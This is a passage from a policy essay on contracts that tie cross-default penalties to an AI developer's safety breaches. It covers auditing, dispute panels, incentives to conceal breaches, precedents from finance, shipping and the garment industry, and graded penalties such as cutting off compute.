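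Control over publication raises a similar problem. Anthropic could veto METR's review under their agreement, though it made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact only sensitive information. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that both companies sought editorial restrictions on outside evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information. Developers have secrets worth protecting, but a counterparty needs to know only whether the auditor found a listed breach. The contract can therefore let the developer redact the report while requiring it to disclose whether the auditor found one.

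METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A contract could make redactions less troubling by requiring the same statement from its auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that help describe these limits. The first is the best of current practice, and they count an earlier METR review of Anthropic among the first audits to reach it. At the second, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer, and neither the third nor the fourth is yet feasible. An auditor's certificate in 2026 therefore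 shows only that the auditor found no breach in what it saw. A landlord that treats it as proof of compliance is unknowingly trusting the developer not to have hidden a breach.

Audits also go out of date because companies often update their systems without giving auditors new access. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI models are becoming harder to monitor. A yearly certificate would miss most releases, so the contract should require a fresh check of each Covered Model and keep the yearly audit for things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions.

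### What developers and governments have promised about audits

Developers' published commitments to outside review vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them:

| Developer | Score for outside review | What the framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Yearly external audits of compliance with the framework |
| Anthropic | 75% | Roughly yearly reviews, limited to procedure |
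| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework |
| Cohere | 25% | Independent attempts to break into its systems, and some outside testing of its models |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 10% each | Possible use of outside experts, with no commitment to an independent audit |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, goes further for its signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that it calls for four layers of oversight:

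1. The company runs controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists what they agreed.

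| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors may therefore start a month before the companies are required to have standards to audit. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A clause triggered by failure to hire an auditor would be easy to apply, but a developer could avoid triggering it by hiring any firm and showing that firm very little.

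If a developer already has an auditor under the accord, the parties can add the contract's questions to that audit instead of paying for a separate one. The auditor reports to the board under the accord, so the contract must also give the counterparties a right to receive the answers and rely on them.

State law may provide more reliable audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes an Illinois law that requires frontier developers to have annual independent audits and sets rules on access and publication. California has created a registry and will bar unregistered firms from offering AI audits, which is another reason to let the developer replace its auditor. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors.

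How an auditor is paid matters as much as the auditor's qualifications. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) compared auditors whom factories chose and paid with auditors whom the researchers assigned at random and paid from a central fund. The second group, whose work the researchers also spot-checked, was much less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits. This suggests that changing who pays can help, but the design combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much payment alone contributed. Counterparties could copy the design by paying into a joint fund and drawing the auditor from an agreed list, though in 2026 that list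 would be short.

### Regulators

A regulator can often demand records that a counterparty can't. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the AI Office can require documents from a developer and evaluate its models. Counterparties also pay almost nothing to rely on a regulator's finding.

However, the counterparties can't make a regulator investigate, and a regulator's silence doesn't mean the developer complied. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts to audit frontier AI. They recommend that private auditors do the audits while governments set standards and punish auditors for negligence. Regulators can also act too hastily, as the Commerce Department may have done with its June order against Anthropic.

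A regulator's finding works best as an additional trigger for default, used when the authorities have already investigated. If it is the only trigger, most breaches will never lead to a default.

### Arbitrators and expert panels

An arbitrator or panel would be most useful when the parties agree on the facts but not on what the framework required. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was largely this kind of dispute. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model ships, but a contract can create one.

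Arbitration resembles a private trial and can take more than a year. An expert panel can be faster because it answers a narrower question. Under British construction law, a party to a building contract can ask an adjudicator to rule on a dispute, normally within 28 days, and the ruling binds both sides unless a court or arbitrator later decides differently. Builders don't have to wait years for payment, and a hurried mistake can still be corrected, though that may be hard in practice if a landlord has already leased the building to someone else.

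A panel can also prevent two counterparties from reaching opposite conclusions. The market for credit derivatives, which pay out when a borrower defaults, has a comparable system under ISDA's rules. A committee of dealers and investors decides whether a default has happened, and its answer applies to contracts across the market. Members often hold such contracts themselves, so they may gain or lose from their own decision. AI counterparties could use the same structure with members who have no stake:

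> The Panel's finding binds every party to a Linked Contract. If the Developer fails to produce a record within five business days of the Panel's request, the Panel may presume that the record would have supported a finding of Safety Default.

The second sentence is needed because the developer controls the evidence and could otherwise defeat a complaint by losing the logs. The first sentence works only if every linked contract includes it, because a panel can't bind a company that never agreed to its authority.

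A contract can use the certificate, the auditor and the panel in sequence. A provider that suspects a breach states its reasons on day 0. The developer hands over the certificate and logs by day 5, the auditor reports on the facts by day 25, and the panel resolves any remaining disagreement by day 53. This is slower than a notice based on reasonable belief, and the developer may have released the model before the panel meets. But the auditor could settle the simplest cases within a few days, for instance if the logs contain no record of a test.

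### Why linked contracts reward concealment

Any body that decides whether a breach has happened, except a newspaper informed by a whistleblower, relies to some extent on what the developer records and reveals. Cross-default makes honesty riskier for the developer, because a single admission can endanger several contracts.

Research on loans suggests that this danger is real. In *Debt Covenant Violation and Manipulation of Accruals* (1994), DeFond and Jiambalvo studied 94 companies that had reported breaking a debt covenant. They examined accruals, the adjustments accountants make when a firm earns income or incurs a cost before cash changes hands. Managers have some discretion over these adjustments, and in the year before the breach they raised profits by more than the companies' circumstances seemed to justify. In *Debt-Covenant Violations and Managers' Accounting Responses* (1994), Sweeney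 studied 130 such companies and found that managers nearing default chose accounting methods that increased income. The costs lenders imposed for a default helped explain how managers responded.

Those samples contain only companies that broke a covenant, so they leave out any that avoided a breach by adjusting their accounts. Dichev and Skinner, in *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (2002), dealt with this by comparing many borrowers' figures with the limits in their loans. Unusually few borrowers had just missed a limit, and unusually many had just met it. Some may have done so honestly, for example by raising new equity. But the pattern shows that companies work hard to stay within a limit when crossing it is costly.

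These borrowers had auditors and detailed accounting rules. AI developers have more freedom because evaluations have no agreed rules. A developer could make a dangerous model look safer by giving it less time on each task or by choosing an easier test. It could also avoid learning bad news. If the company could lose a data centre over an employee's answer to an internal survey, managers might word the question more carefully or stop asking it. Anthropic says it disclosed its missing filters partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. Its lawyers might have advised against this if the disclosure had put several contracts at risk.

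A rough calculation shows how the incentive grows with the number of contracts. Suppose reporting a breach costs the developer all its linked contracts, while hiding it costs the same contracts plus a penalty for concealment, but only if someone finds out. Reporting is cheaper on average if

> P > N × V × (1 − q) / q

where P is the penalty for concealment, N is the number of linked contracts, V is the value of each contract to the developer, and q is the chance that someone discovers a hidden breach. If each contract is worth $100 million and the chance of discovery is 25%, a single contract requires a penalty above $300 million. Five linked contracts require one above $1.5 billion, which a court might refuse to enforce and a developer might be unable to pay.

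### Protecting honest reports

Making it less expensive to report a breach is more practical. In the same example, suppose a developer that reports promptly faces only an investigation and a short suspension, which together cost $20 million. If hiding the breach still puts all five contracts at risk, reporting is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery exceeds 4%. The chance may be lower than that for a breach that leaves no logs.

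Aviation already protects reports in this way. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for an accidental violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or crimes. A safety clause needs the same limit, because otherwise a developer could skip a test to beat a rival and escape default by confessing the next day:

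> A breach that the Developer reports within 72 hours of discovery is not a Safety Default, unless the Developer committed it knowingly or fails to follow the agreed plan to correct it.

The contract should also say that candid internal opinions about risk can't by themselves establish a default. Employees could then answer a survey honestly, and the auditor could read their answers, without giving a landlord a reason to end the lease. Employees who report a concealed breach need protection too. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who disclose serious dangers, but it doesn't cover everyone who might know about a skipped test. The contract could extend similar protection to contractors and other employees.

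A developer can still make vaguer promises in the first place. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, and some rewriting may be honest in that sense. They also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A contract that lists its own tests reduces the temptation to make the public framework vaguer, because the developer gains nothing under that contract by doing so. But the developer will then have more reason to negotiate hard over the list, and the public may never see which tests ended up in the contract.

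## Contracts that already tie penalties to non-financial conditions

Contracts in other industries already tie penalties to non-financial conditions, such as a borrower's carbon emissions or the state of a factory's fire exits. Five of these schemes have run long enough for a drafter to see how people use the penalties and how companies get around them. The penalties range from a slightly more expensive loan to a ban on selling to hundreds of clothing brands.

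### Loans with a sustainability target

In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate depends partly on whether the borrower meets environmental or social targets. In 2020, for example, JetBlue and its lenders tied the rate on a credit line to a published score of the airline's environmental and social performance. *Private Debt for Public Good* (Cuttino, 2024) covers more than 125 of these agreements signed by American public companies between 2018 and 2021.

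None of the loans treated a missed target as a default. The interest rate moved by one to five basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and in about a third of the loans with public pricing terms, a borrower that missed its target only lost a discount. If a loan had several targets, a penalty applied only when the borrower missed all of them.

| What the borrower does | What happens |
|---|---|
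| Misses its target | It pays up to five basis points more, or loses its discount |
| Doesn't report its results | It pays the maximum penalty (55% of loans) or the ordinary rate (45%), but isn't in default |
| Gets a discount by mistake and doesn't repay it within about ten days of a demand | It is in default, because it owes money |
| Lets its debts grow past an agreed limit | It is in default |

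The sums are small. On JetBlue's $550 million credit line, five basis points is $275,000 a year if the airline borrows the full amount, which companies rarely do. Cuttino calculates that even twice that wouldn't pay for five days of JetBlue's advertising. The lenders gave far more weight to financial health. Hewlett Packard's rate could move by 62.5 basis points with its credit rating, more than six times as much as with its sustainability target.

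Verification is also weak. The borrower and its lenders agree on the targets, with help from a "sustainability agent" that usually belongs to one of the lenders and disclaims any duty to verify the results. About half the loans require an outside auditor to certify the figures, and another fifth use a score or certificate from an outside body. The rest rely on the borrower's own calculations. Companies often publicise these loans when they sign them but don't have to disclose missed targets, so outsiders can't tell how many are missed.

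Cuttino argues that the penalties are small because the targets hardly affect the lenders' own returns. Banks with a public reputation to protect make these loans, while investors who buy and trade corporate loans mostly stay away. If missing an emissions target made a borrower much less likely to repay, those investors should want the adjustment too. A cloud provider may have just as little financial stake in whether a developer has tested its model for biological-weapons risks. It could easily agree to a safety clause that earns both companies good publicity but costs the developer almost nothing to break.

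Price penalties can be much larger than those in Cuttino's sample. Anthropic's chip financing from Broadcom adds 400 basis points to the interest rate on new borrowing during a Breach Period, eighty times the sample's largest adjustment.

### Environmental duties in project finance

The Equator Principles are voluntary rules for banks that finance large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. *At last, EP4 is launched* (Greep, 2020) reports that 110 banks spent three years agreeing on the fourth version. A bank that adopts the Principles must write environmental and social duties into its loans as covenants, so a borrower that breaks one can be put in default on the whole loan.

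Under the rule reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Equator Principle 8*, the bank should first work with a non-compliant borrower on a remedy and give it a grace period. If the borrower still doesn't comply, the bank may use its remedies, "including calling an event of default, as considered appropriate". The Equator Principles' drafting guidance for member banks, *EP Guidance for EPFIs on Loan Documentation* (2014), is firmer and normally treats a material breach as an event of default. An event of default can then trigger any ordinary cross-default clause in the borrower's other loans, so a drafter doesn't have to invent a way for a non-financial promise to trigger linked defaults.

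Some of the standards come from outside the loan, including the laws of the country where the project is and, in many countries, the performance standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group. The borrower must also follow an action plan written for the project. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Revised Equator Principles may make projects more costly to finance* explains that an independent consultant reviews the assessments of the riskiest projects, and that independent monitoring continues after the bank has lent the money. The Equator Principles also require each full member bank to have its own procedures independently reviewed at least every three years, although the reviewer looks at only a sample of deals.

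Nobody appears to have published a count of defaults that banks called over these covenants. Member banks report how many projects they finance, but that doesn't show how often they enforce the covenants. The phrase "as considered appropriate" leaves enforcement up to the bank, which may prefer to keep collecting interest.

Most of the banks that financed the Dakota Access oil pipeline had adopted the Principles. In 2016, the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and its supporters protested that the authorities had not consulted the tribe properly. Under the Principles at the time, projects in the United States generally only had to comply with American law, so the banks had no obvious breach to act on. Several European banks sold their shares of the loan instead. According to Business Law Today, the fourth version requires banks to consider whether international standards should supplement local law,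 even in countries such as the United States.

That revision applied only to banks that stayed, and the four largest American banks left the Principles in 2024. Leaving didn't cancel the covenants in loans they had already signed, which is an advantage of a contract over a pledge, but the banks could write future loans differently.

### One development bank's ban and the other four

Development banks lend to governments for projects such as roads and power stations, and private firms compete to build them. A bank that catches a firm paying bribes or rigging bids can debar it, meaning exclude it from future contracts the bank finances. Before 2010, the firm could often keep working on projects financed by other development banks.

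The World Bank's *Agreement for Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions* closed much of that gap. The bank signed it in April 2010 with the African, Asian and Inter-American development banks and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Robert Zoellick, then the World Bank's president, summarized it as "Steal and cheat from one, get punished by all", according to Devex's *Development banks formalize joint corruption campaign*.

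Among the five schemes, this is the closest to true cross-default. The second bank acts because the first one did and doesn't investigate again. A ban spreads only if it meets several conditions:

- The first bank found fraud, corruption, coercion or collusion, as the banks have jointly defined them.
- It published the decision.
- The ban was initially for more than a year.
- The bank acted within ten years of the misconduct.
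- It did not simply adopt the decision of a national authority or another international body.

The one-year minimum reflects how serious the misconduct was, unlike the threshold in most debt clauses. Under the last condition, a bank that copies a decision can't pass it on as its own, so a ban can't spread twice.

The agreement also requires each bank to separate its investigators from its decision-makers, give the firm notice and a chance to respond, and sanction it only if misconduct is "more probable than not". The agreement doesn't require an appeal, though the World Bank has a Sanctions Board of outside members that hears contested cases. Any bank can decline to enforce another's ban for legal or institutional reasons, as long as it tells the others.

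The World Bank's annual sanctions reports have typically listed dozens of firms and individuals that it barred because another development bank had done so. In 2013 the World Bank barred the Canadian engineering firm SNC-Lavalin and more than 100 affiliates, for up to ten years, over projects in Bangladesh and Cambodia. Four years later, a Canadian judge excluded wiretap evidence in the Bangladesh case and acquitted two of the firm's former executives and a businessman of bribery. The ban could still have been justified, because the company had accepted it in a settlement and a criminal court requires stronger proof. But a developer would reasonably worry about losing several contracts over an allegation that later failed in court.

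IFC (2010) describes debarment as making a firm ineligible for "any future activities" that the bank finances, so a firm halfway through building a bridge can usually finish. In that respect, debarment is gentler than cross-default. A similar clause for AI would let suppliers refuse a developer's new orders while still filling its existing ones.

The order in which the banks acted also matters. Seven institutions agreed on common definitions in 2006, but five of them agreed to enforce each other's bans only in 2010. The European Investment Bank, which also finances projects, accepted the definitions but was not among the five. The agreement covers only dishonesty, so if a firm builds a poor road without lying about it, it may lose that contract, but the other banks won't bar it under this agreement.

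### Ships that lose their class

A classification society sets technical rules for ships, inspects the ships and certifies those that comply. Members of the International Association of Classification Societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, certify more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage. A ship that holds a valid certificate is "in class".

Suppose a surveyor finds badly corroded steel in a cargo ship and gives the owner three months to replace it. The owner misses the deadline, and the society suspends the ship's class. Several contracts can then react:

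| Contract | Typical effect of losing class |
|---|---|
| Hull insurance | Under the Institute Time Clauses, a standard London form, cover ends automatically unless the insurer agrees otherwise |
| Mortgage | The owner has usually promised to keep the ship insured and in class, so the lender may call an event of default |
| Charter (the contract for hiring the ship) | The hirer may be able to stop paying or, in a serious case, end the contract |

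These contracts work like the common certificate described earlier, and none of them has to mention another. The insurer also has a reason to care about the condition, because it pays if the ship sinks.

Automatic termination could leave a ship uninsured at sea, so under the standard London form the cover continues until the ship reaches its next port. An AI contract might need a similar delay if hospitals depended on the developer's models. Lloyd's Register's rules also let an owner who finds a surveyor's demands unreasonable appeal to a committee, which can order a special examination.

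There doesn't seem to be a public count of the policies, mortgages and charters that have ended this way. They are probably few compared with the repairs the system forces, because a ship without class can hardly trade, so its owner usually has a strong reason to fix it.

The main weakness is that the owner chooses and pays the classification society. In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and spilled thousands of tonnes of oil. French courts found that the Italian society RINA had renewed the ship's certificate after an inadequate inspection, and the country's highest court upheld RINA's liability in 2012. Owners facing expensive repairs have also moved to more lenient societies. The international association's rules now stop a ship from escaping overdue repairs by moving between members, but an owner can still go to a society outside it.

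A ship can also lose its class for reasons unrelated to its condition. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western classification societies withdrew from Russian ships, and the Indian Register of Shipping certified dozens of vessels linked to Russia's state shipping company. An auditor could similarly drop an AI developer for political reasons, which is another reason to let the developer replace the auditor.

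### Garment factories in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands and global unions responded with a binding agreement, now the International Accord (2023). It requires the brands to stop buying from a supplier that refuses to make its factory safe. By September 2026 it had 300 signatory brands, which bought about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to the International Accord (2026).

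A chief safety officer, independent of the brands, unions and factories, directs the inspections and publishes the reports. The brands must require each factory to complete its repairs on a fixed schedule, and must negotiate prices that make the repairs affordable.

Since June 2020, a separate body, the RMG Sustainability Council, has carried out the inspections in Bangladesh. ("RMG" stands for ready-made garments.) The RMG Sustainability Council (2022) sets out three stages for factories that fall behind:

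1. The factory gets a letter listing what it has failed to do, and has five days to report on those failures. Refusing to let inspectors in is enough to start the process.
2. If it misses the deadlines in the letter, it must attend a meeting with the brands and agree to a dated action plan.
3. If it fails to carry out the plan, the council asks every brand that lists the factory to end its business with it, and publishes the decision.

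A factory that can't afford the repairs can ask the brands for help, and the council suspends the process until that request is settled. The chief safety officer may also allow extra time at the second stage.

Most factories that enter the process don't lose their customers. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) counted 1,881 factories in the scheme, of which 1,026 had never entered the process. Of the 855 that had, 514 (about 60%) had left it after inspectors verified their repairs, and 341 were in the first two stages. The council ended business with three more factories that month.

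By June 2026, inspectors had confirmed the correction of 81% of the 156,325 hazards they had found, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Few voluntary safety schemes have comparable results. However, these figures don't isolate the effect of the threat of losing customers, since factories also received training, engineering advice and sometimes money.

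#### How the Bangladesh scheme weakened

The scheme nearly ended because one factory challenged its expulsion. The Daily Star's *Accord's extension now more difficult* reports that Smart Jeans, a manufacturer in Chittagong, went to court after the Accord's brands cut it off. In August 2018, Bangladesh's High Court told the Accord to leave the country by the end of November (The Financial Express, *HC asks Stitching BD Accord to leave country by Nov 30*, 2018). The Accord's leaders then negotiated with the factory owners' association and agreed in 2019 to hand over their work in Bangladesh to the new council, where factory owners hold a third of the board seats.

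Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), written with two other campaign groups, argues that the council has become too lenient. The council ended business with 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. Some of the fall may have good causes, such as the worst factories having already closed or improved. But the groups object to a rule that lets the council grant extra time partly because a factory has corrected 90% of its original hazards. The remaining 10% might include a missing fire alarm. An AI contract that excused a developer who had completed nine of ten tests would have the same flaw if the unfinished test was the one for biological weapons.

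Using customs records, the groups found that at least 44 of the 57 factories expelled by October 2024 were still exporting more than sixty days after expulsion, at least 13 of them to brands that had signed the Accord. The groups aren't neutral, because they want the factory owners to lose their power over the scheme, but shipping records are much harder to dispute than opinions about leniency.

Until 2019, expelling one factory also ended the brands' business with every other factory under the same ownership. The Accord gave up this automatic penalty in return for a promise that the owners' associations would withdraw, within four weeks, a customs document that expelled factories need to import materials duty-free. The groups found that withdrawal took more than thirteen months on average. The brands were then supposed to cut off the owner's other factories, but the council never required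 them to. A drafter who replaces an automatic penalty with a promise from the other side's trade association should expect similar delays and lack of enforcement.

### Do strong penalties need outside findings?

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who finds the breach | Strongest consequence | Can the accused appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability-linked loans | The borrower and its lenders | The borrower, often with an auditor | Up to five basis points | No special procedure |
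| Equator Principles | Governments, the IFC and the project's plan | The bank, with advice from a consultant | Default on the loan | No special procedure |
| Cross-debarment | The development banks jointly | The bank that investigates | A ban by all five banks | Depends on the bank |
| Ship classification | The classification society | The society's surveyor | Loss of insurance, mortgage default and loss of the charter | Often, within the society |
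| Bangladesh accord | The safety scheme, using agreed building standards | The scheme's inspectors | Loss of all signatory brands as customers | None in the council's procedure |

In all three schemes that affect several contracts at once, someone other than the accused finds the breach, using standards the accused didn't write. The loans with self-set targets carry the mildest penalty. This pattern fits the idea that people accept harsh consequences only when they trust the finding, though five cases are too few to prove it.

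These contracts provide a right of appeal less consistently. The Bangladesh procedure gives a factory repeated warnings but no right of appeal, while a brand can take a dispute with a union to binding arbitration in The Hague. Smart Jeans might have sued even with a right of appeal, but a court would have had less reason to step in if an independent panel had already heard its case. An AI developer would have far better lawyers than a garment factory, so leaving a right of appeal out of an AI contract would be even riskier.

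The severity of a penalty may depend as much on the counterparty's own interests as on the quality of the finding. Insurers pay for sunken ships and development banks lose money to fraud, but sustainability-linked lenders lose almost nothing when a borrower misses its target, and they charge very little for a miss.

Bangladesh is the most relevant exception for AI drafters. The workers in danger had no contract with the brands, just as most of the danger from a skipped evaluation falls on people outside the contract. After a disaster and under public pressure, the brands still accepted a strong duty to unions that could enforce it. Unions brought two arbitration cases against brands in 2016, and one brand settled for $2.3 million. A cloud provider that ignored a developer's safety breach would be accountable to no one unless the contract gave someone outside the deal a similar right to enforce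 it.

### What AI has and what it lacks

AI has one advantage over all five schemes because developers have few alternative suppliers. Anthropic, for example, has committed more than half of its cloud spending to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An expelled garment factory can look for buyers among thousands of brands, and a shipowner can find another classification society, but a developer that lost those three companies would struggle to replace them quickly.

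Developers have also written down many of their promises, and California law requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks. But each developer writes its own framework, as a borrower sets its own sustainability targets. Counterparties need a common definition of breach before they can share a finding of one, and the development banks' experience suggests that the definition should start with dishonesty. Suppliers that can't agree on what makes a biological-weapons test adequate could still agree that a developer must not hide the theft of a model or claim to have run a test it skipped.

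AI safety commitments also lack an inspector with a right of entry. In Bangladesh, a factory that turns inspectors away breaks the rules, and the public can read the inspectors' findings. AI auditors still have to negotiate access with each developer, and sometimes what they may publish. They also have less time to do their work. Inspectors visit a Bangladeshi factory every four or five months and the building has mostly stayed the same, while a developer may release several new models in that time.

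## Setting thresholds, cure periods and penalties

Once an auditor or panel has confirmed a breach, the contract has to establish how serious it is, how long the developer has to fix it, and what the counterparties may do in the meantime. No sensible developer would sign a contract that let every supplier leave over a late report, but a developer in a hurry would skip a biological-weapons test if the only penalty were a small fee.

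### Measuring seriousness without money

A cross-default clause in a debt contract excludes small defaults by setting a minimum amount, such as $20 million. A skipped safety test has no dollar amount, so the drafter needs another way to separate minor breaches from serious ones.

When a borrower breaks a covenant, Schwarcz looks at the consequences as well as the covenant itself. Paying property tax late is minor if it only leads to a fine, but serious if the authorities may sell a building that secures the loan. Safety breaches vary in the same way. A late report is a paperwork problem if the model passed all its tests, but it may hide a danger if nobody tested the model.

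Asking a panel to weigh the danger of each breach would restart the arguments about risk that a good trigger avoids. The clause can instead sort breaches by facts that an auditor can check:

| Level | What puts a breach there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A document is late, but every Covered Model in use has completed its listed tests | A Risk Report arrives two weeks late |
| Serious | A Covered Model is in use without a listed test, or the developer has hidden a Listed Incident or loosened a Protected Commitment | A model goes on sale before its biological-weapons test |
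| Knowing | A senior officer approved a serious breach in advance, or someone falsified or destroyed records | A certificate lists a test that nobody ran |

The top level is the hardest to prove because it depends on what people knew. Emails and release approvals will sometimes show this, but when they don't, a panel should treat the breach as merely serious.

Schwarcz adds in a footnote that a repeat offender should at some point face severe remedies. A contract could treat a third late document within twelve months as a serious breach. Counting breaches can tempt a developer to hide the third one, but the developer can't easily hide that a report due on a public website is missing.

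### Time to put it right

Schwarcz proposes that lenders give notice and wait at least thirty days before using a severe remedy for a secondary default. The borrower may not have noticed a minor breach, so a warning is often enough to get it fixed. This approach is well suited to minor breaches such as a late report.

A cure period works badly for a skipped test. Suppose a test takes two weeks and the contract allows thirty days to cure. The developer could release its model today, beat its rival to market, run the test next week and never be in default. The drafter can prevent this by requiring the developer to withdraw the model within 48 hours and keep it off the market until the test is complete. The developer still gets thirty days, but it can't earn money from the untested model while the model is withdrawn.

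The contract should also define "complete". A developer that runs the overdue test has fixed its original failure, but if the test shows that the model can help someone build a weapon, the public is no safer if the model then goes back on sale. The cure should therefore include any safeguards the framework requires for that result.

Some breaches can't be cured. Schwarcz's examples include a borrower that lets its insurance lapse before a fire and one whose financial records no longer exist. An AI developer could be in the same position if it had deleted the logs of a test, or if it had published an untested model's weights, since it can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded. For such breaches, the contract should specify a substitute, such as repeating the test under an auditor's supervision, or go straight to a stronger penalty.

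### Automatic or optional?

Termination should remain the counterparty's choice, because a developer could otherwise escape an expensive contract by breaking its promise. Milder penalties carry less of this risk. They work better if they apply automatically, because the counterparty then can't ignore the breach to keep its customer happy.

If a counterparty's right to act on a default is optional, it can also charge for waiving that right. In 2024 a lawyer told Schwarcz about a borrower pressured to pay 1% of its total financing commitment for the waiver of a minor default, a payment Schwarcz suggests calling a "ransom". At the same rate, a waiver under the deal reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) would bring SpaceX about $450 million without making the untested model any safer. A safety clause could forbid charging for waivers and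 allow a waiver only on conditions that reduce the danger, such as finishing the test by a fixed date.

The drafter must also decide whether each counterparty can act alone. Under cross-acceleration, the cloud provider could act only after the landlord had terminated. This would protect the developer from a provider that seizes on a breach nobody else minds, but the landlord may never terminate. A better rule would make every counterparty wait for a confirmed finding. A second opinion would still protect the developer, and no company would have to give up its own contract before the others could respond.

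### A ladder of penalties

The penalties can then rise with the seriousness of the breach and the time the developer takes to cure it.

| Step | What happens | Nearest existing remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | The counterparty identifies the breach and the cure period starts | Notice and a grace period in a loan |
| 2. Outside review | An auditor checks the missing work and other recent releases at the developer's expense | A bank's review of a suspicious payment |
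| 3. Higher fees | The developer pays a surcharge until it cures the breach | Default interest |
| 4. Halt on new training capacity | Suppliers deliver no more computing power for training | A lender's refusal to make new loans |
| 5. Termination | Each counterparty may end its contract | Acceleration of a loan |

Schwarcz recommends that lenders combine three milder remedies for secondary defaults. Notice and a grace period let the borrower fix the problem. Default interest compensates the lender and gives the borrower a reason to fix it quickly. A ban on dividends adds pressure because managers worry that shareholders will sell. A fast-growing AI developer may not pay dividends, so its contract would need to restrict something else that its managers and shareholders value, perhaps share buybacks and executive bonuses.

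He is less sure about stopping a borrower from taking on new debt or making new investments, because this could block good projects as well as reckless ones. He advises against suspending payments on subordinated debt (debt that ranks behind other loans), since the missed payment would usually be a default itself. The same problem could arise in AI contracts if the penalty for a breach were a halt on training, and the halt made the developer commit a second breach by missing a delivery date it had promised to a customer.

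Higher fees encourage a quick cure but are unlikely to deter a breach that could earn the developer billions. The default interest rates in Schwarcz's examples range from two percentage points above the ordinary rate to three times the ordinary rate. If a developer paid $1.25 billion a month for computing power, as Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in May 2026, a 10% surcharge would cost $125 million a month and take two years to reach $3 billion.

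The supplier shouldn't keep the surcharge, because it would then profit from a finding of breach and from a slow cure. The money could go into the joint fund that pays the auditors. But this makes the surcharge look less like compensation, so a court might be more likely to treat it as a penalty.

### What a compute provider can switch off

In March 2024, Heim and colleagues set out several ways for a compute provider to act against a customer that breaks the rules. A provider could:

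- refuse to supply computing power above a set amount until the developer proves it has taken the required steps
- slow or limit a suspicious workload during a review
- turn off the workload that causes concern
- reduce the customer's total computing power
- fine the customer
- cut the customer off completely and report it to the authorities

They were mainly concerned with government rules, but they also suggested that providers could add safety conditions to their own terms of service and enforce them. The list needs little change to work in a private contract.

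Providers can carry out some of these steps far more easily than others. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a whole account as "highly feasible", because providers already do it, but thought providers could not yet cut off a single model without access to the customer's code or data. The contract should therefore require the developer to withdraw an untested model itself, and let the provider cut off the account if the developer fails to do so.

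### Cutting off users and cutting off training

A developer can use the same chips to serve users, such as hospitals, and to train new models. Cutting off service to users hurts people who had no part in the breach and removes the revenue that the developer needs to pay its suppliers. Cutting off training mostly hurts the developer, by delaying its next model.

The right step also depends on which model is dangerous. Stopping the training of a new model does not protect the public from one already released, and interrupting a hospital's service does not reduce the danger from a model still in development. If a developer skips a pre-release test, it should withdraw the untested model and leave the others running.

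A shutdown can be limited to specific models. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the June 2026 export controls, its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). With more notice, Anthropic might also have been able to keep the two models available to some users. A contract meant to protect hospitals should therefore require the developer to prepare a list of essential users in advance.

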